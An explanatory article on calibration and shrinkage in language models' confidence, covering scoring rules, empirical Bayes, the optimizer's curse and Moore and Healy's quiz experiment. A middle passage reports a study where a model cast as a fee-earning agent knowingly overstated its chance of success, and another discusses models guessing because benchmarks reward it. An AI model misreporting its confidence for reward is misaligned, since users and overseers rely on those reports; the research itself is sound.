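# How to Tell Rational Shrinkage from Bias in AI Systems' Judgments of Themselves and Others

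## What calibration, shrinkage and bias mean

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. The strict version goes back to the statistician A. P. Dawid in 1982. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain it with a weather example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. It should rain on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, and the same should hold for every other percentage she uses.

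Researchers now run the same test on large language models, the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. They ask a model many questions, have it state the probability that each answer is right, and compare those probabilities with the results. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all since superseded. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and got 79% of the answers right. Their confidence was too high on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where accuracy averaged 58.6%, and mostly too low on science trivia and school-level reading questions, which were easy for them. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard–easy effect.

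An evaluator has to decide what, if anything, went wrong to produce these numbers. The models' reported confidence may be consistently too high. The tests may have been harder than the questions the models usually get. The models may have been unable to distinguish easy questions from hard ones, in which case middling confidence on both was the best they could do. Or they may have been rewarded for sounding sure. The cause matters because rescaling the reported confidence helps only in some of these cases.

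### Measuring the mismatch

Signed overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy. For the 11 models, it is 88 minus 79, or 9 points. Errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence on ten answers and gets seven right, then gives 60% on ten more and gets eight right. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so signed overconfidence is zero, even though confidence is off by 20 points in each set.

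Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this cancelling. The evaluator groups answers by stated confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group. In the example just given, ECE is 0.20. ECE has several limits, one of which is that its value depends on where the evaluator draws the group boundaries.

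The Brier score can be calculated without grouping answers. It is the average of (r − y)², where r is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. At a stated probability of 90%, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is p and reports r, the expected score is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which is smallest when r equals p. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the score to rank 15 models on 200 private four-option questions. Guessing at random and stating 25% each time would give an expected score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, much worse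 than guessing this way.

Discrimination, which is separate from calibration, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to a coin flip. Halving every confidence a model states would damage its calibration without changing its AUROC.

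The word "overconfidence" covers three different errors. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, the standard source on the distinction, illustrate them with quizzes. Overestimation is rating your own performance above what it was, as when a student who got three of ten questions right thinks he got five. Overplacement is rating yourself higher relative to others than the real difference warrants, as when a student guesses that she came top but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being surer of a belief than its accuracy warrants. When researchers ask people for ranges that should contain the true answer 90% of the time, the ranges contain it less than half the time.

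In most language-model tests, the evaluator asks for confidence one question at a time. This makes it impossible to distinguish overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure of a single answer is the same as overrating one's chance of being right. Over a whole test, the evaluator can distinguish them by asking for an expected total score and for how certain that estimate is. For example, a student who is convinced that she failed but actually passed is overprecise and has underestimated herself.

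### Fifty easy questions and fifty hard ones

A pattern that looks like bias can arise without any bias. For example, a model might face 100 questions, with a 90% chance of answering each of 50 of them correctly and a 50% chance on each of the others, but be unable to distinguish the two groups. Its expected total is 45 plus 25, or 70, correct answers, so it reports 70% confidence on every question.

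The model reports 70% confidence in every answer, and 70% of its answers are correct, so it is perfectly calibrated when the answers are grouped by reported confidence. When they are grouped by true difficulty, it is 20 points overconfident on the hard half and 20 points underconfident on the easy half, a textbook hard–easy effect. On a test made up of only the hard half, it would be 20 points overconfident overall.

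The 70% here is a prior, which is what an estimator expects before it sees evidence about the case at hand. A signal is imperfect evidence about that case, equal to the truth plus noise. Suppose something in each question's wording marks it as easy or hard, and the mark is right four times in five. Of the 50 questions marked easy, 40 are easy and 10 are hard, so the model should expect 36 plus 5, or 41, right answers and report 82%. The same calculation gives 58% for the questions marked hard. If the marks were always right, the proper reports would be 90% and 50%, but because the marks are noisy, both reports move closer to 70%. This pull of an estimate from the signal toward the prior is called shrinkage. A noisier mark makes it stronger, and a useless mark brings every report back to 70%.

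| What the model can detect | Reports | Gap on easy half (points) | Gap on hard half (points) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | −20 | +20 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| A mark that is right four times in five | 82% or 58% | −12.8 | +12.8 | 0 | 0.196 | 0.64 |
| True difficulty | 90% or 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.170 | 0.74 |

ECE is zero in every row, so the model with no information is as well calibrated as the model with all of it. Better information narrows the gaps and improves the Brier score and AUROC.

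The model reports 82% and 58% equally often, and the average is 70%, its starting estimate. This follows from the law of total expectation, which implies that a rational estimator's possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average to its present belief. Formally, E[E[X | Y]] = E[X], where X is the quantity in question (here 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one) and Y is the evidence still to come. Evidence may raise or lower the estimate, but the estimator cannot expect it to raise the estimate on average. If the prior fits the whole set of questions, mean confidence over that set equals accuracy, so shrinkage can produce overconfidence on hard questions only with a matching amount of underconfidence on easy ones.

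### Four explanations for a mismatch

The ±20-point gaps in the example arise because the evaluator grouped the answers by a fact that the model could not see. A sensible estimate made without that fact will look too high in one group and too low in the other. Similarly, Moore and Healy point out that a quiz taker's best estimate of her own score looks regressive to a researcher who already has the true score. The reports don't need correcting, and only better information about difficulty would close the gaps.

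Testing the model on only the hard half of the questions creates a prior mismatch, in which a prior that fits one population of tasks is applied to a test drawn from another. The model reports 70% confidence but gets only 50% of the answers right, so the overconfidence is real for anyone who relies on its reports. But it comes from the choice of questions. An evaluator who removes every question that is easy for models will get this result even from a model that was well calibrated on the original mix. Telling the model about the new mix, or recalibrating it on the new questions, may be enough to fix the problem.

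A report is distorted when it departs from what the estimator's own information supports, and "genuine bias" should mean this kind of distortion. If the model in the example reports 80% on every question, it is overconfident by 30 points on the hard half, underconfident by 10 points on the easy half, and overconfident by 10 points on the full set. Shrinkage toward a fitting prior cannot produce that overconfidence on the full set. For the same reason, sorting on the truth cannot by itself account for the 9 points of net overconfidence that Michael and colleagues measured across all their question sets. Prior mismatch still could, and they attribute part of the overconfidence to test items hard enough to produce it.

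Training can distort a model's probabilities. OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice options were well calibrated after its initial training on text. They were less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, part of the post-training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

Rescaling a model's stated confidence is sometimes enough to correct miscalibration. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the stated confidence of four models, including Google's Gemma 3 27B, had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27. Refitting the scale with isotonic regression, which can stretch or squeeze reports but never reverse their order, reduced ECE to between 0.005 and 0.032. The reports therefore carried sound information on the wrong scale. A successful refit doesn't show what caused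 the miscalibration, though, because refitting on the test population also corrects a prior mismatch.

The remaining explanation is incentives, which can lead a system to report something other than what it believes. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that under such grading, guessing never has a lower expected score than saying "I don't know", so a model tuned to do well on benchmarks learns to guess when it is unsure. They propose stating a confidence threshold in the instructions and setting the penalty for errors to match. With a threshold of 90% and nine points off for each error, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 90%.

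In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) tested how incentives affect the confidence a model reports. They gave gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, the role of an agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. In one experiment, they told the model its true chance of success, either 85% or 15%, and let it report either number. Because the model knew its true chance, any gap between that and its report had to come from the incentive. The model reported 85% on 56% of the tasks where its true chance was 15%, and it almost never did the reverse.

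On real mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own odds of being right, its overconfidence was 0.096 when it was asked plainly and doubled to 0.192 inside the game. Its confidence also became less informative, as the difference in mean confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 0.285 to 0.139. The prompt told the model that it was a "strategic" agent and should maximise its payoff, so the experiment shows how a model responds to a motive it is given, and is weaker evidence that ordinary training produces such a motive.

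Strictly, a strategic report is also a distortion under the definition, because it departs from what the information supports. It is worth treating separately because the underlying estimate may be good. More practice at estimating will not help if reporting a different number still earns a higher reward.

### What a model's information supports

An evaluator needs to know what the estimator's information supports before calling a report distorted. In the 50/50 example, this is stipulated. With people, researchers can often estimate it reasonably well. For example, Moore and Healy model a quiz taker's gut feeling after the quiz as her signal, and her estimate of her score as her interpretation of that signal. People also know things they fail to express, but the problem is worse with a language model. Its information is spread over billions of numerical weights, and some of it may affect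 the internal computation without reaching the report.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, three small models whose internals can be inspected. They paired correct answers with incorrect ones and scored a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer ranked higher. They then compared rankings based on the model's output probabilities with rankings by a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The probe's rankings gave higher knowledge scores for all three models, with an average relative gap of 40%, ranging from 14% in Llama to 57% in Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had never produced it in about 1,000 attempts.

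There is a similar split between a model's stated confidence and its internal signals of correctness. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They found one direction in the models' internal activity that tracks how likely an answer is to be correct and another that tracks the confidence the model will state, and the two directions are nearly unrelated. They conclude that the models contain information about whether their answers are correct but fail to express it in their stated confidence. Sarfati and colleagues report a compatible result for Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict news events. A probe of its internal states was better calibrated than its stated confidence.

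These results are suggestive, but researchers train a probe on answers they have already marked right or wrong, and the model had no such labels when it wrote its report. So even if a probe can extract a fact from the network, the network may not have been able to use it.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask whether language models have degrees of belief at all. They find it plausible but unproven. They also doubt that the usual methods would detect such beliefs if they existed. A stated confidence is one random draw from several that the model might have produced. The consistency of repeated answers depends on sampling settings that the user chooses, and output probabilities apply to fragments of text, not to claims about the world.

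This uncertainty also applies to the 50/50 example. Suppose a probe could separate the easy questions from the hard ones inside the model that reports 70% on all of them. If we consider only the information that reaches the model's reports, 70% is the best available estimate, and the ±20-point gaps appear because the evaluator sorted the questions by their true difficulty. But the same gaps are a distortion if we count everything in the model's weights, because the model is then discarding evidence that would have supported 90% and 50%. Its reports and score are identical either way, so an evaluator has to specify which information the model should be expected to use before calling it biased.

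## Why the best estimate is often pulled toward the average

In statistical decision theory, the best estimate to report is the one with the lowest expected loss. Finding it requires a probability distribution over the unknown quantity and a loss function, which specifies how bad each possible error is. When the loss is squared error and the evidence is noisy, the best estimate usually lies between the value the evidence suggests and the prior mean. Under other loss functions, it can differ from the mean of the distribution, even if the distribution is sound.

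### Combining a prior with a test score

Suppose an AI system has to estimate its success rate on one family of tasks, such as fixing bugs in small programs. Its true success rates across all task families average μ, with a standard deviation of τ. On this family it has a test score y, which equals the true rate θ plus random error with standard deviation σ. If the true rates and the errors both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, Bayes' rule makes the probability density of θ, given the score, proportional to

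exp[−(θ − μ)²/2τ² − (y − θ)²/2σ²].

The first term comes from the prior and the second from the score. The exponent is quadratic in θ, so this distribution, the posterior, is also normal. Its mean lies at its peak, where the derivative of the exponent is zero: (μ − θ)/τ² + (y − θ)/σ² = 0. Solving for θ gives the posterior mean:

m = μ + B(y − μ), where B = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

B is how far the estimate moves from the prior toward the score, as a fraction of the gap between them. It is close to 1 when the score is precise and close to 0 when the score is mostly noise.

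The posterior mean m is the best report under squared error because, for any report a, the expected loss is E[(θ − a)² | y] = Var(θ | y) + (m − a)². The first term does not depend on a, and the second is zero only when a equals m. This holds for any distribution, and only the simple formula for m requires the normal assumption.

In one example, the system's success rates across families average 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and on one family it succeeds in 20 of 25 trials, or 80%. The sampling error of 25 trials is about 10 points, since √(0.6 × 0.4/25) is 0.098. B is then one half, and the best estimate is 70%. An exact calculation from the counts of successes and failures, with a beta distribution as the prior, gives 70.4%. The estimate is below 80% because the system can score 80% on a family through ability or luck, and families with true rates near 70% are much more common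 than families with true rates near 90%.

Holding the sampling error at 10 points throughout, the mean squared errors are:

| Task families | Raw score | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All families | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| True rate of 60% | 0.010 | 0.0025 |
| True rate of 80% | 0.010 | 0.0125 |

Shrinkage halves the expected squared error overall but raises it for a family whose true rate is 80%. Over repeated tests, the system's estimates for that family would average 70%. This 10-point gap adds 0.01 to the squared error. Shrinkage also halves the random error, which then adds 0.0025, for a total of 0.0125 compared with 0.01 without shrinkage. Shrinkage reduces the expected error for any family within about 17 points of the average, which covers about 92% of them.

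Statisticians call an estimator biased if its average over repeated tests differs from the truth. By that definition, the system's estimate for the 80% family is biased by 10 points. But it isn't distorted, because the true rates average 70% across all the families the system puts at 70%. A user who sees only the estimates can therefore use them without correcting them.

That holds only while the prior fits. If the families in a new test average 50% and the system still expects 60%, its estimates will be 5 points too high on average. With 100 trials per family, sampling error falls to about 5 points, B rises to 0.8, and the average overestimate drops to 2 points. Error from a mismatched prior should therefore decrease as the system gets more evidence about each case.

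### Learning the prior from the group

The system may not know the average or the spread of its success rates. Charles Stein proved in 1956 that raw scores can be improved on even then, as long as there are at least three quantities to estimate. He and Willard James published a simple estimator in 1961. Take k scores, each with independent normal error of known variance σ², and choose any fixed point μ₀ in advance. The James–Stein estimate of the quantity behind score yᵢ is

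μ₀ + [1 − (k − 2)σ²/S](yᵢ − μ₀), where S is the sum of (yⱼ − μ₀)² over all k scores.

When k is three or more, the shrunken estimates have a lower total expected squared error than the raw scores, whatever the true values are. With one or two quantities, no estimator can have a lower expected error than the raw scores for every possible set of true values. The quantities don't have to be related, though the improvement is tiny if the true values lie far from μ₀. The guarantee covers only the total, so some individual estimates can get worse, as the estimate for the 80% family did.

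Empirical Bayes explains where the formula comes from. If the true values have a normal prior centred on μ₀, the scores vary around μ₀ with variance τ² + σ². Then (k − 2)/S is an unbiased estimate of 1/(τ² + σ²), and the whole bracket is an estimate of B. The method estimates the prior's spread from the group's scores. If they vary much more than noise alone would make them, most of the variation is real, and the estimates should shrink only a little. The average score can also serve as the centre μ₀, which changes k − 2 to k − 3 and raises the minimum number of quantities to four.

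For example, ten task families might score 40, 48, 48, 56, 60, 60, 64, 72, 72 and 80%, each with a sampling error of 10 points. Their average is 60%, and S is 1,408. The term in brackets is 1 − 700/1,408, or 0.50, so the estimate for the top family is again 70%, this time without a prior set in advance.

The best estimate depends on which group's average it is pulled toward. If the top family is a coding task, and the system's coding families average 75% with the same spread of 10 points, shrinking toward that average gives 77.5%. An evaluator who calls a self-estimate of 70% too low may be using a narrower group than the system did.

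### Choosing the option with the highest estimate

People and AI systems often make estimates in order to choose between options. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains that when you pick the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate tends to be too high, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own. In the paper's simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and the estimates have a standard error of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that much. With 30 such options, the expected disappointment is about 2. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting some of the paper's simulation results, confirm that the expected disappointment falls as the true values move apart.

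In the running example, the best raw score among 30 task families would average about 89%. The true rate of the family that achieved it would average about 74%, and so would its posterior mean, so shrinkage removes the whole 15-point gap. Shrinkage works because the posterior mean is the expected true value given all the data. Picking an option by looking at the same data adds no information, so it cannot make the estimate wrong on average.

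The correction depends on an accurate prior. If the system believed that its success rates varied by 20 points between families when they really varied by 10, it would shrink too little, putting the top family at about 83% and leaving 9 points of the gap. A 2026 blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, notes that Smith and Winkler and a similar paper a year later both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the prior from all the options together. The idea is also used in industry. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that their version reduced bias more than existing methods in evaluations at Meta, even when its modelling assumptions were badly wrong.

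*Rational overoptimism (and other biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) uses the same selection effect to explain why rational people can look overconfident. It considers agents who update correctly but start from different priors. An agent who picks the action that seems most likely to succeed is more likely to have overestimated that action's chances than to have underestimated them. An observer with a different prior will therefore find the agents too optimistic about their own choices. The agents will also tend to credit their successes to their choices and blame their failures on outside factors, which looks like a self-serving bias.

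A second paper, *Overconfidence by Bayesian-Rational Agents*, extends the argument to overprecision. Van den Steen (2011) notes that an agent gives too much weight to information whose precision it overestimates and too little to information whose precision it underestimates. These mistakes don't cancel out, even when the agent is right about precision on average. Suppose two signals each have an error variance of 1, and therefore a precision (one divided by the variance) of 1, but the agent believes the precisions are 1.5 and 0.5. It gives the signals weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and expects its combined estimate to have an error variance of 0.5. The actual variance is 0.75² + 0.25², or 0.625, so the agent is surer than it should be. Van den Steen finds that this overprecision tends to grow as agents get more data.

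How far this excuses the agents' overoptimism depends on whether it is reasonable for their priors to differ. If their priors fitted the options they face, selecting among those options would produce no overoptimism, as the 30-family example shows. Van den Steen's agents are therefore cases of prior mismatch. They reason correctly from priors that are wrong in ways they cannot see, so anyone relying on their estimates will still be misled.

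Experience doesn't always correct such priors. Lemoine (2024), in *Rationally misplaced confidence*, shows that overconfidence and underconfidence can each persist under rational learning when effort and ability reinforce each other. Beliefs about ability affect how hard an agent tries, and effort affects how much it should learn from the result. These results are all theoretical. They show that persistent overconfidence is possible without faulty reasoning, but do not establish how much of any real agent's overconfidence arises this way.

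### When errors cost more in one direction

Squared error penalizes a report that is 10 points too high as much as one that is 10 points too low, even though one error is often worse than the other. A system that overstates its success rate may take on work and fail at it, while one that understates its rate may only miss out on work it could have done.

Suppose the penalty is h for each point of overestimation and l for each point of underestimation. Raising the report a slightly increases the penalty by h per point if the true value θ is below a, and reduces it by l per point if θ is above a. The best report is where the expected increase and reduction balance: h × P(θ < a) = l × P(θ > a), which gives P(θ < a) = l/(h + l). The best report is therefore a quantile, the value with that much probability below it, and it is the median when the two penalties are equal.

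After 20 successes in 25 trials, the system's belief about its success rate has a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of about 7 points. If overestimates are penalized three times as heavily as underestimates, its best report is the 25th percentile, about 65%, and if the penalties are reversed, it is the 75th percentile, about 75%. The belief is the same in both cases, so an evaluator who doesn't know the penalties cannot infer the belief from the report.

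More evidence helps separate the two. With 100 trials, the belief is narrower, and the same penalties for error move the report by 3 points instead of 5. If a system's reports stay 5 points low however much evidence it has, these penalties cannot explain the gap.

Linear penalties have a more drastic effect on the stated probability of a yes-or-no event. Suppose a model assigns its answer a 70% chance of being right, and its penalty is the absolute gap between its stated confidence r and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Its expected penalty is 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r, or 0.7 − 0.4r. This falls until r reaches 100%, so the model minimizes its expected penalty by reporting 100% confidence.

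A scoring rule can penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence and still reward honesty. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) propose a score for language models that equals the stated confidence s for a right answer and s + ln(1 − s) for a wrong one. At 99% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores about −3.6. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected score is s + (1 − p)ln(1 − s), which is highest when s equals p. This makes it a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score.

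### When to answer and when to abstain

Most tests of language models record only whether the model answered and whether it was right. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses k points, and "I don't know" scores zero. If the chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of p − k(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above k/(1 + k). This threshold is 50% with a 1-point penalty, 75% with a 3-point penalty, and zero with no penalty.

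For example, suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. Without a penalty, abstaining on those 40 gives it 60 points, while guessing gives it an expected 68. With a penalty of 1 point per error, guessing lowers its expected score to 36. The penalty changes the best policy but not the model's beliefs.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give partial credit. The same incentive to guess can enter training. Damani, Puri and colleagues counter it in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) by adding a Brier score to the reward.

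### Guess rates in autumn 2026

AA-Omniscience, from the AI comparison company Artificial Analysis, is a test of factual knowledge that penalises errors (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, so answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 50%. The instructions tell models to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. The test also has a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to get fully right. People often read this as how frequently a model guesses when it doesn't know.

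Leading models differ widely by this measure. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), published three weeks earlier, reports 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The company's results page for *AA-Omniscience v1.1* adds accuracy and a net score for Claude Fable 5.1, since superseded by Fable 5.2. These figures let us calculate how often each model was right when it gave an answer. In the table, asterisks mark values calculated from the published ones.

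| Model | Accuracy | Net score | Guess rate | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48%* | 46 | 4% | 96%* |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | 54 | 11% | 93%* |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 65%* | 48 | 50% | 79%* |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 68% | 46 | 69%* | 76%* |

Fable 5.1 gave a wrong answer to about two-thirds of the questions it failed to get right, which sounds like severe overconfidence. But three quite different models could produce almost exactly its results on 100 questions:

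- One model has a 75% chance of being right on each of 90 questions, knows this, and abstains on the other ten. Since 75% is above the threshold of 50%, it is right to answer all 90.
- Another knows 65 answers for certain and has a 10% chance on 25 more. It knows that those 25 are long shots but answers them anyway, perhaps because guessing was free in its training.
- A third has the same knowledge as the second but believes that its chance on the 25 hard questions is 90%.

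All three would average 67.5 right answers, 22.5 wrong ones and ten abstentions, for a net score of 45 and a guess rate of 69%. Only the third has a false belief, although the second, whose beliefs are accurate, has a bad policy for this test.

Low guess rates are just as ambiguous. Gemini 4 Argon was right on 96% of the questions it answered. It might have had almost no chance of getting the rest right, or it might have lost points by abstaining on many questions where it had a 60 or 70% chance. The instruction to answer only if confident doesn't specify a percentage, so two models with the same beliefs could reasonably use different confidence thresholds.

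Artificial Analysis uses more than one scoring rule. Its overall Intelligence Index, described in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, gives accuracy a weight of 10% and avoiding wrong answers a separate weight of 5%. Under these weights, answering one more question helps a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results only if the answer has more than about a 58% chance of being right. For a model with Opus 5.5's results, the threshold is about 84%.

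We can learn a little more by comparing models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that the guess rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy. If the two models have roughly the same factual knowledge, nearly all the answers the newer one withheld would have been wrong, so it must have had some way of recognising them. We can't tell from these rates whether the older model could also recognise its wrong answers but gave them anyway.

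To find out, an evaluator can state a confidence threshold with a matching penalty, as Kalai and colleagues propose, and compare accuracy and error rates as the threshold changes. The second model in the list would drop its 25 long shots once it took the penalty into account. The third would still answer them at a threshold of 75%, because its estimated chance of being right is 90%.

A more direct method is to ask for a probability with each answer, as Wu and colleagues did with twelve models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3, all well behind the current frontier. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 49 to 84 points, and every model had a negative score under their scoring rule. A user who accepted answers only when the stated confidence met a threshold would have done worse, averaged over all thresholds, than one who never accepted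 any. Errors this large are strong evidence that the stated confidence was wrong for those questions, which a guess rate alone could not have shown.

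## How unequal knowledge of oneself and others skews comparisons

Comparing yourself with someone else takes two estimates, and you usually have better evidence for one than for the other. The estimate with weaker evidence shrinks further toward the prior. After an easy test, two people with equal scores can therefore each believe, on good grounds, that they did better than the other, and after a hard test that they did worse. Moore and Healy built their theory of overplacement on this difference in evidence.

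### Two estimates from one signal

In the theory, someone has just finished a quiz and doesn't know her score yet. Her score is S + L, where S is the average score on the quiz, which is high when the quiz is easy, and L is the amount by which her own skill or luck puts her above or below that average. Before the quiz, she expects S to be m, with variance vS, and L to be zero, with variance vL. Another person's score has the same S but a separate L, with the same mean and variance. After the quiz, she has a gut feeling about her own score, y = S + L + E, where E is noise with mean zero and variance vE. S, E and each person's L are independent and normally distributed.

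The variance of her signal is V = vS + vL + vE. With normal distributions, the best estimate of any quantity moves away from its prior mean by the surprise, y − m, multiplied by that quantity's covariance with the signal and divided by V. Her own score has both S and L in common with the signal, so the covariance is vS + vL. The other person's score has only S in common with it, so the covariance is vS. This gives:

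Own score: m + [(vS + vL)/V](y − m)

Other person's score: m + [vS/V](y − m)

The formula for her own score is the shrinkage formula from the previous section, with vS + vL as the prior variance and vE as the noise. The weight on the prior is therefore vE/V. Moore and Healy give it as (vL + vE)/V, which is the correct weight for the other person's score. This must be a slip, because it would leave some weight on the prior even with no noise, and they rightly say that someone who sees her score exactly should believe it.

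Suppose she expects a score of 5 out of 10, and the variances are 4 for S, 2 for L and 2 for the noise. V is 8, so her estimate for herself moves by three quarters of the surprise and her estimate for the other person by half. If her signal is 9, she puts herself at 8 and the other person at 7. If it is 1, she puts herself at 2 and the other person at 3.

On a quiz where the average score is 9, the average signal is also 9. The quiz takers underestimate their own scores by 1 point on average and other people's by 2, so each expects to beat a typical opponent by 1 point. On a quiz where the average is 1, they overestimate their own scores by 1 point and other people's by 2, so each expects to lose by 1 point. In general, if the quiz average is d points above what people expected, average overestimation is −(vE/V)d and average overplacement is (vL/V)d. These have opposite signs, so easy quizzes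 produce underestimation with overplacement, and hard quizzes produce overestimation with underplacement.

Estimation errors come from noise in her signal and vanish if she learns her score. Placement errors remain, because she still can't tell how much of a good result is due to the quiz and how much to her, and reasonably credits some of it to herself. If she knows she got 9, she should estimate the other person's score at 5 + (4/6) × 4, or about 7.7, so the gap grows from 1 point to 1.3. The gap would close only if she learned how others did, or if everyone always got the same score (vL = 0).

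These two errors, like others caused by shrinkage, average to zero over a mix of quizzes that the prior fits, so they can't explain why an agent overplaces itself on average over such a mix.

Smaller average errors don't always mean better estimates. Suppose the quiz taker believes that her noise has a variance of 0.5, when it is really 2. She moves her estimate by 92% of the surprise instead of 75%, and on the easy quiz she underestimates herself by only 0.3 points on average. Her estimates look less skewed, but their mean squared error is 1.74, compared with 1.50 under proper shrinkage. An evaluator who looks only at the average errors on easy and hard tests would prefer the overprecise agent.

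### The quiz experiment

Moore and Healy tested the theory on 82 people at Carnegie Mellon University. Each took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, with an easy, a medium and a hard quiz on each of six topics. Before each quiz, participants gave a probability for every possible score from 0 to 10, for themselves and a randomly selected person who had already taken the quiz. They did this again after the quiz, before learning their scores. They then graded their own answers and estimated the other person's score once more.

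Participants earned up to $25 for their rank on a quiz and up to $2 for each prediction, under a proper scoring rule. Each person's pay was the average of their earnings from five randomly chosen rounds.

Moore and Healy measured overplacement by taking the difference a participant expected between their own score and the other person's, then subtracting the actual difference. Someone who expects to win by two points and does so has an overplacement of zero. *Bayesian Overconfidence*, a conference paper on the same experiment, gives the average estimates at each stage. The table combines these estimates with the placement results from the journal article.

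| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected own score before the quiz | 5.16 | 5.30 | 5.63 |
| Estimated own score after the quiz | 8.64 | 5.93 | 1.50 |
| Actual own score | 8.86 | 5.92 | 0.71 |
| Estimated score of the other person after the quiz | 8.26 | 6.15 | 2.95 |
| The same, after learning one's own score | 8.50 | 6.21 | 2.35 |
| Overestimation | −0.22 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Overplacement | 0.48 | 0.04 | −1.36 |

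All four predictions held. On easy quizzes, participants underestimated their own scores but overplaced themselves relative to others, and they did the opposite on hard ones. On the hard quizzes, the gap between their own score and the score they expected of the other person grew from 1.45 to 1.64 points once they knew their own score, as the theory predicts. On the easy quizzes, the gap stayed about the same.

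Participants also gave more weight to actual scores when judging themselves and more to prior expectations when judging others, as they should when they know more about themselves. In a regression, each extra point of actual score raised a participant's estimate of her own score by 0.86 points and her estimate of the other person's by 0.31. Her prior expectation had a weight of 0.08 in the first estimate and 0.28 in the second. The quiz's true difficulty helped predict her estimate for the other person even after controlling for her own score, so participants must have used other clues, such as how obscure the questions looked.

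People who were less sure of their own scores made more regressive estimates. The wider a participant's 90% range, the more she underestimated herself on easy quizzes (a correlation of 0.45) and overestimated herself on hard ones (0.47). Shrinkage would produce this pattern, but the limits of the scale would produce some of it anyway. Scores on the hard quizzes averaged 0.71 and couldn't fall below zero, so anyone who spread her probabilities widely was bound to have too high an average.

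Other results fit less well. If the noise were the same on every quiz, participants would always move the same fraction of the way from their prior to the true average. Calculations from the table, using an overall prior of 5.36, show that they moved 94% of the way on easy quizzes and 83% on hard ones when judging themselves, but 83% and 52% when judging the other person. Moore and Healy suggest that people have better information on easy quizzes. For example, someone who knows the capital of the United States knows that she knows it and can guess that others do too.

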